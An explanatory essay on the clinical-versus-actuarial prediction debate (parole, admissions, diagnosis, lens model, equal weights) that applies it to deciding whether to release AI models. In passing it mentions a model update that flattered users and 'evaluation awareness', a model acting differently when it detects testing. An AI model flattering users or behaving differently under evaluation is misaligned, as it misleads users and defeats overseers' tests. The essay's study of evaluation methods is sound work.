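# Clinical versus actuarial judgment, and how to weigh expert impressions of AI models

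## What is the dispute between clinical and actuarial judgment, and why does it matter for testing AI models?

Psychologists have long disputed whether predictions about a case should come from an experienced person's judgment of the facts (clinical judgment) or from a fixed formula applied to those facts (actuarial judgment). The dispute developed around predictions about parolees, patients and students, and it now bears on a choice AI developers face before releasing a model.

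Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a new version of a chatbot. Automated tests of its behavior look good, and the few users who have tried it like it. But several experienced employees who have spent hours talking with it report that something seems wrong, though they can't say exactly what. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real case of this kind, in which an update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users.

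### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the dispute its modern form in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Psychologists at the time disagreed about whether statistics could reveal anything about a single person. Gordon Allport had argued in 1942 that they could not. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, he wrote, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because the causes lie in the pattern of his own life. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill argued the opposite in 1952. He reasoned that if every patient were unique, a doctor's memory of earlier patients would be as useless as a statistician's table, since both are records of what happened to other people. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), a computer scientist's rereading of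 Meehl's book, places Meehl between these positions but closer to Hill.

Meehl returned to the uniqueness objection decades later, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). Grove and Meehl imagine a dictator who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette once, but lets the prisoner choose between a revolver with one live round in six chambers and a revolver with five. There is no series of games to average over, yet nobody would say the choice makes no difference. Grove and Meehl concede that there is a real, related problem. Any person belongs to many groups with different rates of suicide or recovery, and somebody has to choose which group's rate to use as that person's probability.

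Meehl's own question was narrower than the philosophical dispute. He asked whether an expert or a formula predicts more accurately when both have the same information about the same cases. In most comparisons published since then, the formula has been at least as accurate as the expert.

A parole study from Pennsylvania helps define the terms. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes the study, which Carroll and colleagues published in 1982. The state's parole board decided 743 cases and granted parole in 84.7% of them. Before each decision, an interviewer with access to earlier staff reports met the prisoner, rated factors such as the risk of future crime, and made a recommendation. The board followed that recommendation in every case but one.

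The interviewers used *clinical judgment*, which means combining information about a case in one's head, through experience and intuition, to reach a prediction or decision. The term comes from the psychologist's clinic, but admissions committees and loan officers use clinical judgment too.

To score a prediction, researchers compare it with a later outcome, called the *criterion*. In Pennsylvania the criterion was whether the board counted a parolee as a failure within a year, for instance because the parolee absconded, faced a new criminal charge or went back to prison. About 25% failed. That figure is the *base rate*, the share of the relevant group that has the outcome. The base rate shows how accurate a person could be with no skill. Someone who predicted success for every parolee without reading any files would have been right about three times in four.

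*Validity* is how closely a measure or judgment tracks the criterion. Researchers often report it as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The highest correlation between any of the interviewers' ratings and any of the outcomes was .06, so the ratings predicted almost nothing. A formula using only the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached .22. Dawes and colleagues rightly call even this "(very) modest". The formula accounts for about 5% of the variation in outcomes (.22 squared), so it was still a poor guide to what any one parolee would do.

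A formula of this sort is a *mechanical rule*, a fixed procedure that always turns the same information into the same prediction. Mechanical rules need not involve statistics. Recht's example is a tax credit that depends on whether a person's income and expenses pass certain thresholds. An *actuarial rule* is a mechanical rule whose predictions are based on recorded outcomes of past cases. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied parole in Illinois. He took 21 factors, such as age and work history, and counted how many were in each man's favor. The count alone was mechanical, but Burgess made the rule actuarial by looking up what had happened to men with high and low counts. Recht reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. A parole board can use these rates to estimate a new prisoner's risk.

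### Collecting information and combining it

An expert who assesses a case gathers facts and weighs them to make a single prediction. Meehl's question concerns only the weighing. Test scores and interviews can each be weighed by judgment or by formula. A psychologist can form a hunch from a page of test scores, and a clerk can enter an interviewer's ratings into an equation. Both sides often overlook the distinction between gathering and weighing, and the formula's defenders then wrongly seem to be saying that test scores are better evidence than interviews.

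Grove and Meehl allow subjective impressions as inputs to the equation, such as a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn" or a skilled clinician's rating on a scale. One of their examples is a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items included psychiatrists' opinions on whether a patient had an anal or an oral character.

Experts can be good at gathering information but bad at weighing it to make a prediction. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* includes a passage from Meehl's book about skilled readers of case files, who rated a number of fairly complex factors based on clients' initial interviews. A crude index of those ratings correlated .62 with the clients' later progress in the sample from which the researchers had built it, and .52 in a fresh sample of 47. The same three readers also predicted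 progress directly from the same interviews, but their predictions had no validity and they did not agree with one another.

In a 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease that Dawes and colleagues summarize, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then rated each slide's overall severity. The overall rating bore almost no relation to how long the patient lived, while a statistical combination of their nine feature ratings had a modest relation to it. The formula still depended entirely on the pathologists to examine the slides and rate the features.

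Gathering information can be hard to separate from weighing it. Dawes and colleagues ask whether a "gestalt characteristic", an expert's sense of the case as a whole, is an input that a formula may use or already combines information. They leave the question open, and they point out that people have already interpreted nearly every input to a formula in some way.

### Where the question applies

Meehl set ground rules for a fair comparison. The expert and the formula should have exactly the same information, and researchers should test the formula on cases they didn't use to derive it. New cases are necessary because a formula partly fits the accidents of its first sample, as the fall from .62 to .52 above shows. Researchers have often broken the rule about equal information, nearly always by giving the expert more. This doesn't undermine the formula's wins, but it leaves unclear whether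 the expert's wins came from better weighing or from the extra facts.

The dispute also covers only predictions with a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether someone will break parole within a year. Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions, such as what is troubling a patient. The data must also be in a form that a formula can use, though a person may have to record it. Recht observes that formulas can use far more kinds of data now than in 1954, because language models can process written medical records.

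Meehl judged both sides on their average over many cases, and Recht thinks this condition almost decides which side wins by itself. The Brier score, a common way of grading forecasts, illustrates his argument. It is the average, over all cases, of the squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Suppose a parole board knows only that a quarter of its parolees will fail. If it predicts a 0% chance of failure for everyone, it scores 0.25. If it predicts 25% for everyone, it scores 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875, the best score possible with a single figure for everyone. Likewise, within any group of people whose recorded facts are identical, the best prediction for each person is the group's failure rate. That rate is a statistic, so a good enough statistical rule cannot lose. But nobody knows the rate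 in advance. People estimate it from the past, and the estimate becomes less accurate as the population changes.

Recht's argument also assumes that both sides use only the recorded facts. In Meehl's example of a case where they don't, a table shows that a professor goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. A *broken-leg case* is one with a rare, decisive fact that the rule does not take into account. Such a case seems to call for an *override*, an expert's decision to set aside the rule's recommendation. Meehl did not deny that clinicians might spot broken legs. But he ended his book with the thought that "always the actuary will have the final word," because he wanted someone to count how often clinicians were right when they said they had spotted one.

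### Metrics and impressions in model testing

Developers want to predict *model character*, the stable pattern in how a model treats people and tasks, such as honesty, warmth, deference or recklessness. They have two main ways to do this before release.

A *formal metric* is a number produced by a fixed test of a model. A developer might write a thousand conversations in which a user shows off a bad business plan, run the model on all of them, and count how often it praises the plan. The developer can then run the same test on each later model and compare scores. OpenAI calls tests on stored sets of questions "offline evaluations". It also runs A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

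A *tester impression* is a person's overall sense of how a model behaves, formed by interacting with it rather than scoring it on a fixed scale. OpenAI informally calls the sessions that produce these impressions "vibe checks". The testers are experienced model designers with a thorough knowledge of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI acknowledges that the work involves "judgment and taste".

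Like the interviewer, a tester gathers information that is in no file and forms a verdict at about the same time. When some of OpenAI's testers said the model "felt" slightly off, that could have been a piece of evidence or a finished prediction. A metric such as a flattery score is more like one of the three facts that went into the parole formula than like the formula itself. Adding a pass mark makes it a mechanical rule, but the rule becomes actuarial only once somebody has recorded how earlier models with similar scores behaved after release. People at a release meeting who look at twenty metrics and then talk the decision over are still exercising clinical judgment.

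Meehl's conditions are also harder to meet here. Someone would have to define and measure the criterion, which might be the share of real conversations in which the released model flatters people into bad decisions. Cases are scarce if each release counts as one, since OpenAI lists only five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year. Conversations are plentiful, but a single release decision covers all of them. Prisoners know when they are talking to a parole interviewer, and a model may similarly recognize that it is probably being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. This may change how the model behaves and so distort either a metric or an impression.

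When the metrics and the testers disagree about whether to release a model, the developer cannot follow both, because it must either ship the model or withhold it. Clinicians also proposed using both methods, and Grove and Meehl dismissed the idea. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts that the applicant will do badly, the school must still either admit or reject the applicant.

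The developer therefore needs a policy for when the testers' impression and the metrics disagree. The impression can *override* the metrics, so that if experienced testers object, the developer holds the model back despite good scores. The policy could also let testers approve a model that failed. Alternatively, the impression can *yield*, so that the metrics alone determine whether the model is released, and the testers' unease goes to the people who design the next round of tests. Grove and Meehl would similarly place a clinician's hunches in the phase of discovery. Or the impression can *supplement* the metrics, as one recorded input among several. For example, the developer might decide beforehand that if most testers are uneasy, the highest acceptable flattery rate drops from 5% to 2%. If nobody decides beforehand how much the impression counts, the people in the release meeting will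 weigh it in their heads, which is clinical judgment.

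## How often do statistical rules beat experts?

In the largest general review, statistical rules were clearly more accurate than experts in 64 of 136 studies, clearly less accurate in 8, and about equally accurate in the other 64. So rules seldom do worse than experts, but they do clearly better only about half the time. A careful review of medical diagnosis found no general advantage for rules. How much to trust these counts depends on how researchers ran the comparisons.

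### Burgess and the prison psychiatrists

Burgess's Illinois parole study, published in 1928, is the earliest comparison of statistical and expert prediction that Grove and Meehl know of. His rule counted how many of 21 factors were favorable, giving each equal weight. The factors ranged from the type of offense to the nationality of a man's father. Prison psychiatrists also sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and doubtful cases.

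Recht and the extracts from Meehl's book in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* give matching hit rates for the psychiatrists but different ones for the statistical rule.

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's rule, according to Meehl | 76% | 69% |
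| Burgess's rule, according to Recht | 86% | 51% |

In Meehl's figures, the rule was slightly worse than the psychiatrists at predicting successes and much better at predicting failures, while in Recht's it matched or beat both psychiatrists on both counts. The two versions may use different cut-offs. Recht's figures treat a man as a predicted success if he had at least ten favorable factors. If Burgess had predicted failure only for men with very few favorable factors, a larger share of his predicted failures would have failed, but he would have wrongly predicted success for more of the men who failed. Meehl's figures differ from Recht's in this way.

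The sources also differ on the size of the study. Meehl's book lists 1,000 parolees and two psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl later called the 1,000 a slip, since Burgess had taken 1,000 men from each of three prisons. They also mention three psychiatrists, not two.

None of this excuses the psychiatrists' poorer results, because they had the easier task. They could call a case doubtful and leave it out of their score, and did so for a sizable share of the men, while the rule had to make a prediction for everyone.

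### From Meehl's twenty studies to Goldberg's profiles

By 1954 Meehl could find 16 to 20 comparisons between statistical rules and experts, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the rule was about as accurate as the expert or more so. The exception, a 1953 study by Hovey and Stauffacher, turned out to rest on inflated statistics and should have counted as a tie. But nearly all the studies predicted success in school or training, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis, and Meehl thought this range too narrow for a sweeping conclusion.

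Several of the rule's good results were draws with experts who had far more information. In a study published in 1943, Theodore Sarbin compared five college counselors, four of them with doctorates, with a clerk who put each student's high school rank and college aptitude score into an equation. The counselors had both numbers, further test results, an eight-page form the student had filled in and an interview. For the 89 women, the counselors' predictions of first-term grades correlated .69 with the actual grades, and the clerk's correlated .70. For the 73 men, the correlations were .35 for the counselors and .45 for the clerk. Grove and Meehl call the men's difference statistically significant, but Meehl wrote in his book that the methods did not differ significantly. With only 73 men, it's safest to call the study a draw.

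Henry Chauncey's 1936 comparison at Harvard was just as close. Three members of the freshman dean's office and an equation each predicted the grades of 100 new students. All four correlations with actual grades were in the .60s, and the equation's was the second highest. In a larger study by Melton, however, an equation predicted the grades of 543 freshmen with a smaller average error than 14 counselors, who had just interviewed the students for 45 minutes or more. Eleven of the counselors were less accurate than the equation, and three were more accurate, but not significantly.

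A later comparison used a task that should have suited experts. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a long questionnaire that produces a profile of scores on separate scales. Psychologists believed that telling psychotic from neurotic patients required reading the whole pattern, so adding up scores should have worked badly. Meehl collected profiles from 861 patients at seven hospitals and clinics, about half of them diagnosed as psychotic, and had 29 clinical psychologists rate every profile on an 11-step scale.

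Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, compares those ratings with a formula that adds three of the scales and subtracts two others. The formula's scores correlated .44 with the patients' diagnoses. The psychologists' correlations averaged .28 and ranged from .14 to .39. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient raised the correlation to .35, still below the formula's.

The gap varied between hospitals. In one sample of 92 patients, the average psychologist did better than the formula, .43 to .39. The formula did better in the other six samples, sometimes by a lot (.45 to .16 in one) and sometimes by a little (.27 to .20 in another). A researcher with only the first sample would have reported that the experts did better, which is one reason to look at many studies together.

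### What the reviews add up to

Grove and Meehl summarize the review of 136 studies, which Grove and colleagues published in full in 2000. The review covered English-language studies since the 1920s that compared human judgment with a mechanical rule for predicting human behavior or health. The experts ranged from parole board members to medical subspecialists, and the rules from a cut-off on one measure to early artificial intelligence. The reviewers excluded studies in which the experts and the rule made predictions about different people. They also excluded some comparisons in which only the experts could decline to predict, so they would probably have excluded Burgess's.

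Many studies made several comparisons, 617 in all. The reviewers took the median difference within each study, so that one with dozens of comparisons counted only once. They then converted the results to a common scale and called a difference decisive if it reached 0.1. Grove and Meehl's examples of a 0.1 difference are a rule that is right 60% of the time against an expert's 50%, and a rule with a validity of .57 against an expert's .50. Recht puts the cut-off at about five percentage points, which doesn't fit the first example, where the difference is ten. A study counted as a tie could therefore have a real difference of several points in either direction.

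The eight wins for experts did not cluster in one field or profession. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the extra information the experts often had. Experience and years of training made little difference to how well experts did against the rules.

Grove and colleagues put the rules' average advantage at about 10%. Suppose an expert is right in about 60 of every 100 cases. If the 10% means ten percentage points, as in the first example above, a rule would be right in about 70, and errors would fall from 40 to 30. If it means 10% more correct predictions, the rule would be right in about 66.

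A rule that gets ten more cases per hundred right than an expert may disagree with the expert on more than ten. For example, they might disagree on 30, with the rule right in 20 of those and the expert in 10. Someone who always followed the rule would do better overall but would still reject the expert's correct judgment in ten cases.

Correlations have to be converted before they can be read as correct decisions per hundred. Suppose a college admits the half of its applicants with the best predictions, and both predictions and later grades follow a bell curve. The share of admitted students whose grades land in the top half is then 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the validity (the correlation between predictions and grades) and the arcsine is in radians. A validity of .50 gives about 67 in every hundred, and .57 gives about 69. So a "decisive" win in the review could mean ten more correct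 decisions per hundred in one study and two or three in another.

In *Mechanical versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel and colleagues (2013) pooled studies in which employers or colleges combined applicants' information either by formula or by judgment. For predicting job performance, the formula's validity was .44 and that of judgment was .28, by coincidence the same figures as in Goldberg's study. By the same conversion, an employer who hired the top half of applicants would find about 64 good performers in every hundred hires using the formula, compared with 59 using judgment. That gain is worthwhile, especially if the formula costs less than a panel of interviewers, but it is much smaller than the improvement of more than 50% in the correlation makes it sound.

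A second general review, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), covered 56 years of research. According to Recht, statistical methods did better than clinicians in 52% of its 48 predictions, about as well in 38%, and worse in 10%. The two general reviews must share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent reviews would be.

Meehl's side has usually counted ties as wins for the rule, because a rule generally costs less to use. That is reasonable when a clerk can apply the rule to numbers already on file. But a tie doesn't show that the rule is more accurate, and the rule saves less money if an expert has to examine each case anyway to supply the numbers.

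### Medical diagnosis

Doctors use short scoring schemes, called clinical prediction rules, to estimate whether a patient has a particular condition. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) compared these rules with doctors' own judgment. It included only studies that applied both methods to the same patients at about the same stage and later used an objective standard to establish who had the disease. The rule also had to have been tested on patients other than those used to build it. Of more than 10,000 titles, 31 studies qualified. They covered 13 conditions, from sore throats to blood clots in the lungs.

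The reviewers compared how many patients each method cleared as free of the disease, and how many of those patients actually had it. They did not score overall accuracy, because missing a lung clot is a very different mistake from ordering an unnecessary scan. In 41 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors did not have the rule's result, while in the other five they could see it. The 41 comparisons divide as follows, with the third row calculated by subtraction.

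| Result for the rule, compared with doctors | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Similar share of missed cases, similar number cleared | 16 |
| Similar share of missed cases, more patients cleared | 7 |
| Similar share of missed cases, fewer patients cleared | 10 |
| Larger share of missed cases, no more patients cleared | 4 |
| Better on one measure, worse on the other | 4 |

By this count, the rules were ahead in 7 comparisons and the doctors in 14. No rule both missed a smaller share and cleared more patients than the doctors did. In the general review, by contrast, rules were ahead 64 to 8.

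However, most of the apparent wins on both sides may come from the threshold each method uses to call a patient positive. A rule designed to miss almost no one who is ill will also call many healthy patients positive, while doctors set their thresholds intuitively and differ from one another. Sanders and colleagues think these threshold differences probably explain the trade-offs they found.

One of their studies, by Kabrhel and colleagues in 2005, shows how much the choice of cut-off can matter. It followed 607 emergency patients with a suspected clot in the lungs, 61 of whom had one. The researchers compared doctors' judgment with the Wells score, which adds up points for signs and symptoms, at two cut-offs. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

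| Method | Clots missed (of 61) | False alarms (of 546) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' judgment | 28 | 131 | 74% |
| Wells score, low cut-off | 13 | 235 | 59% |
| Wells score, higher cut-off | 25 | 120 | 76% |

The same score is 15 percentage points less accurate overall than the doctors at the low cut-off and 2 points more accurate at the high one. But at the low cut-off, it detects more than half of the clots that the doctors missed, so anyone who cares mainly about missed clots would prefer that cut-off even though its overall accuracy is the worst. Studies that report only hit rates, as many older ones did, can therefore favor either side depending on the cut-off, even when neither is better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

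Small studies can hide such a trade-off. In a study of 165 patients with suspected leg clots, doctors cleared 38% of the patients and missed no clots. The Wells score for leg clots, calculated by a junior doctor, cleared 67% but missed 29% of the clots. Because only 28 patients had a clot, the difference in missed cases was not statistically significant, so the comparison is among the rules' seven wins even though the score missed more clots.

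Different thresholds can't explain every case in which doctors beat a rule. Penaloza and colleagues (2013) studied 1,038 emergency patients with suspected lung clots. Doctors cleared 43% of them, and 7.6% of those cleared had a clot. The revised Geneva score, a rule, cleared only 26%, and 13.0% of those had a clot. No change of cut-off could have made the score match the doctors on both measures. It already missed slightly more clots than they did, and clearing more patients could not have reduced that number.

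Goldberg's comparison largely avoids the threshold problem, so the formula's lead there must have another cause. Each psychologist had to spread the ratings over the 11 steps in fixed proportions, and the correlation depends on how well the ratings separate the two groups of patients, not on the choice of threshold.

### Are the comparisons fair?

Meehl worried that some of the experts were weak. One early study used a physician it described only as Bavarian, and Meehl saw no reason to treat his guesses as a fair sample of clinical judgment. Only five of the early studies scored each clinician separately. When researchers did, a few experts sometimes beat the rule, as three of Melton's counselors did. But picking the best performers afterward favors the experts, because some will have been lucky. In Goldberg's study, the top psychologist changed from sample to sample, and the one with the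 best overall record still did worse than the formula. Weak experts may explain some individual results, but they are a poor explanation for the whole record, because experience mattered so little across the 136 studies.

Critics also object that the tasks are artificial. Goldberg's psychologists never met the patients, so his study shows how well they read MMPI profiles, not how well they diagnose people. But Sarbin's and Melton's counselors interviewed their students, and the parole interviewers in Pennsylvania were doing their ordinary jobs. The experts had more information than the rule in most of the 136 studies, and never had less.

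The objection is stronger in medicine, where doctors examining real patients did about as well as the rules. But taking part in a study may have changed how they behaved. In most of the comparisons they filled in structured forms, which can improve diagnosis by keeping doctors from forgetting a symptom. In some studies of ankle injuries and sore throats, they probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray or a throat swab anyway, so they could call a test unnecessary without risk. Doctors may be more cautious when their decisions count. In a randomized trial in France, emergency doctors X-rayed 99.6% of patients with ankle injuries when deciding for themselves, compared with 79% when they applied a rule. By contrast, in two of the three ankle and foot studies that Sanders and colleagues reviewed, the rules had seemed much more wasteful than the doctors.

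Another problem is criterion contamination, in which a prediction, or the person who made it, influences the recorded outcome. In the 1941 study of electroshock therapy, psychiatric staff predicted how each patient would respond, and staff later met to judge how the patient had responded. Grove and Meehl infer that some contamination probably inflated the psychiatrists' score. Even so, the psychiatrists placed only about 45% of the 343 patients in the correct category out of five, compared with about 81% for the 30-item scale.

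Goldberg marks three of his seven samples as "uncontaminated", presumably because the staff who made the diagnoses had not seen the MMPI profiles. The formula beat the average psychologist in all three, by .45 to .16, .46 to .15 and .27 to .20. In the first two, its lead was larger than in any of the other five samples, whereas it should have been smaller if contamination explained the formula's success.

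In the medical studies, contamination could favor either the rule or the doctors. Researchers often calculated a rule's score afterward from patients' records, and many studies don't make clear whether they already knew who had the disease. Such knowledge would favor the rule. Doctors often decided which patients got the definitive test, which could favor the doctors. In a study of 1,065 children with head injuries, the doctors' judgment was their decision whether to order a scan, and researchers identified the true cases from records of scans, observation and readmissions. A child sent home with a minor brain injury would count as healthy unless the child came back. The doctors beat the rule easily, but part of their margin may come from cases nobody found. Sanders and colleagues rated 27 of the 31 studies they reviewed as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects.

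The last objection is that researchers sometimes tested a rule on the same cases they had used to build it. Grove and Meehl think this hardly matters for Burgess, because he had a large sample, gave every factor equal weight and relied on expert opinion to decide which factors were favorable. But according to at least one later account, he gave points to whichever groups had violated parole less often in that same sample, which would weaken their defense. Meehl admitted that several of his early studies had this fault, but thought the crudeness of the rules partly offset it, since eight of the studies had set their weights by judgment or another suboptimal method. Sarbin and Melton avoided this problem by using equations built on earlier groups of students. One of their studies was close to a draw, and the other was a modest win for the equation.

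Grove and Meehl don't list testing on new cases among their review's inclusion criteria. Sanders and colleagues did require it, and the rules they reviewed had no overall lead over experts. The reviews also differ in fields and thresholds, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in their results comes from rules that performed better on the data used to build them than they would have on new cases.

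## Why do simple rules do so well?

Rules do well partly because they always give the same answer to the same case, while an expert who sees it twice may give two different answers. A formula's exact weights also matter little, so even a crude formula can be nearly as accurate as the best one. Finally, researchers usually compare experts and rules by their average accuracy on recorded facts, which makes it very hard for an expert to outperform a rule.

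### Inconsistency and the lens model

Goldberg gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who estimates from phone calls how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist has learned something from years of experience, but boredom, fatigue, illness and distractions also affect the estimates. Suppose two callers give identical answers, one on a quiet morning and the other at the end of a bad night. If the psychologist rates them differently, at least one of the ratings must be inaccurate. This random variation can only make the ratings less accurate on average.

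Psychologists estimate its cost with the *lens model*, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It treats an expert's judgment and the actual outcome as two separate functions of the same cues, such as test scores or answers to questions. Researchers fit one linear formula (a weighted sum of the cues) to the outcomes and another to the expert's judgments. The expert's validity is then

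r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- **r** is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes.
- **Rₑ** is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula fitted to them. It measures how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the outcome (the "e" stands for environment).
- **Rₛ** is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the formula fitted to those judgments. It measures how closely the expert sticks to one set of weights (the "s" stands for subject).
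- **G** is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It measures how well the expert's weights match the ones that best predict the outcome.
- **C** is the correlation between the part of the outcomes and the part of the judgments that the formulas fail to predict. If C is positive, the expert knows something that a weighted sum of the cues misses, such as an unrecorded fact or a telling combination of cues.

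The equation is always true because regression splits both the judgments and the outcomes into a part that a formula predicts and a leftover part. The leftovers don't correlate with any of the cues, so they don't correlate with either formula's predictions. Judgments and outcomes can therefore correlate only through their predicted parts or through their leftovers, and the equation adds these two contributions.

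An admissions officer who predicts students' grades with G = 0.8, Rₑ = 0.6, Rₛ = 0.75 and C = 0 would have a validity of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.36. A formula fitted to the officer's own predictions uses the officer's weights but applies them identically every time, so Rₛ becomes 1 and validity rises to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The best linear formula would reach 0.60. The officer therefore loses 0.12 through poor weights and another 0.12 through applying them inconsistently.

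If C is above zero, the officer has some insight that the copied formula lacks. The second half of the equation is then C × 0.8 × 0.661, or about 0.53 × C. This has to make up the missing 0.12, so the officer is more accurate than the formula only when C exceeds about 0.23.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected lens model results for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. The table gives their averages and those for Goldberg's 29 psychologists, who tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on the MMPI questionnaire. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how large C would have to be for the judge to match the copied formula. It is approximate because it uses averages.

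| | G | Rₑ | Rₛ | C | C needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 259 tasks | .81 | .79 | .80 | .05 | .35 |
| Tasks with expert judges | .68 | .74 | .83 | .17 | .23 |
| Goldberg's psychologists | .68 | .46 | .77 | .08 | .13 |

Experts had more of this extra insight than novices, whose average C was .03, but usually not enough to make up for their inconsistency. Dawes and colleagues concluded in 1993 that the part of a judgment that a linear formula misses is unrelated to accuracy, but that now looks like too strong a claim about experts.

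Rₛ is also an imperfect measure of inconsistency, because an expert who always applied the same complicated rule would have an Rₛ below 1 despite being perfectly consistent. Goldberg replies that, for many kinds of clinical decisions, a linear formula predicts a judge's ratings about as well as the judge's own repeat ratings would. If so, most of the variation that the formula misses comes from the judge's inconsistency.

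### Formulas copied from judges

To test this, Goldberg fitted a formula for each psychologist to predict that psychologist's ratings from the 11 MMPI scores. He did not use the patients' diagnoses, so the formulas could capture only what the psychologists were already doing. Psychologists call this method *bootstrapping*, which is different from bootstrapping in statistics.

For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist did. The gain was small, from an average validity of .28 to .31. When Goldberg built each formula from a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the other profiles, it was still more accurate than its psychologist in 72% of the comparisons.

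Averaging the judges' ratings gives a second check on whether noise is the cause. If 29 people's random errors largely cancel out, a formula copied from their average rating should predict little better than the average itself. The average rating had a validity of .35, and the formula had .33. Averaging many judges also worked better than copying one, but it requires all of them to rate every case.

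In one of the seven samples, of 181 patients, the psychologists did clearly better than their formulas (.20 versus .13). Their linear weights suited these patients badly (G was only .24), but the psychologists picked up something useful that the formulas missed (C was .19).

The gain over experts is also small in later research. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) compared judges with formulas derived from their own judgments in 52 tasks, leaving out studies that gave the judges feedback. The formulas were more accurate in 42 tasks, and the average gain in validity was .07. The gain was .12 for novices but only .03 for experts, with a margin of error that includes zero. In four weather forecasting tasks there was no difference. Novices and experts mostly worked on different tasks, so the contrast may not be due to expertise. Still, a gain of .03 is too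 small to explain why statistical rules have so often done clearly better than experts. Better weights, or at least more suitable ones, must account for some of the difference.

### Equal and random weights

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports a test of whether a copied formula does well because it captures the judge's wisdom about which cues matter most. He and Bernard Corrigan took data from five studies and put all the cues on a common scale. They decided in advance whether each cue should count for or against the outcome, then chose the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each study. They also tried giving every cue the same weight.

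| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas copied from judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate students' grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Graduate students' grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
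| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights overall, and equal weights did better than both in every study. So the judges' sense of how much each cue mattered added little. Knowing which cues to use, and whether each should raise or lower the prediction, was what helped. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that good prediction mostly depends on choosing the right cues and adding them up.

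The faculty ratings are weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the judges' .19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students. The ellipse result may be more persuasive than it seems, because the values did not come from a simple sum. The experimenters multiplied each ellipse's size, eccentricity and grayness in pairs and added the products. A person who had learned this rule should have done better than any weighted sum, but simply adding the three features gave a correlation of .97. Increasing a given feature always moved the value in the same direction, and a sum can approximate many rules of that kind.

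Weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank cases in a similar order. If X and Y are uncorrelated cues on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate .80 despite the reversed weights. The correlation is higher if X and Y are positively correlated, as test scores and school grades usually are.

Adding cues together also cancels some of their separate errors. Suppose each of k cues correlates r with the outcome and s with every other cue. Their sum correlates kr/√(k + k(k − 1)s) with the outcome. Three cues with r = .30 and s = .20 give .9/√4.2, or about .44, compared with .30 for any one cue alone.

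People find this kind of adding hard. Dawes imagines an admissions committee comparing an applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 to one with 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants have test scores between about 500 and 800 and grade averages between 3.0 and 4.0. The first applicant leads by 70 points on the test, which is 23% of the range, and the second leads in grades by 40% of the range. With equal weights the second applicant comes out ahead, but few people would do this calculation in their heads, or do it the same way for every pair.

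Equal weights can still fail in several ways:

- **A cue has the wrong sign.** Two uncorrelated cues that each correlate .30 with the outcome give .42 when added. If someone subtracts one of them by mistake, the result is zero. Occasionally a cue's correct sign is even the opposite of what its own correlation with the outcome suggests, because of how it overlaps with other cues. Dawes and colleagues say this is rare in the problems they reviewed.
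- **The cues are on different scales.** If a college adds raw test scores to raw grade averages, the grades hardly count. In the review of 136 studies, Grove and Meehl report, simple sums of raw scores did less well than weighted formulas.
- **Some cues are useless.** Adding seven cues unrelated to the outcome or to anything else would reduce the .44 above to about .27.
- **More of a cue is not always better or always worse.** Both a very high and a very low body temperature are dangerous, so a doctor would first have to convert temperature into its distance from normal.
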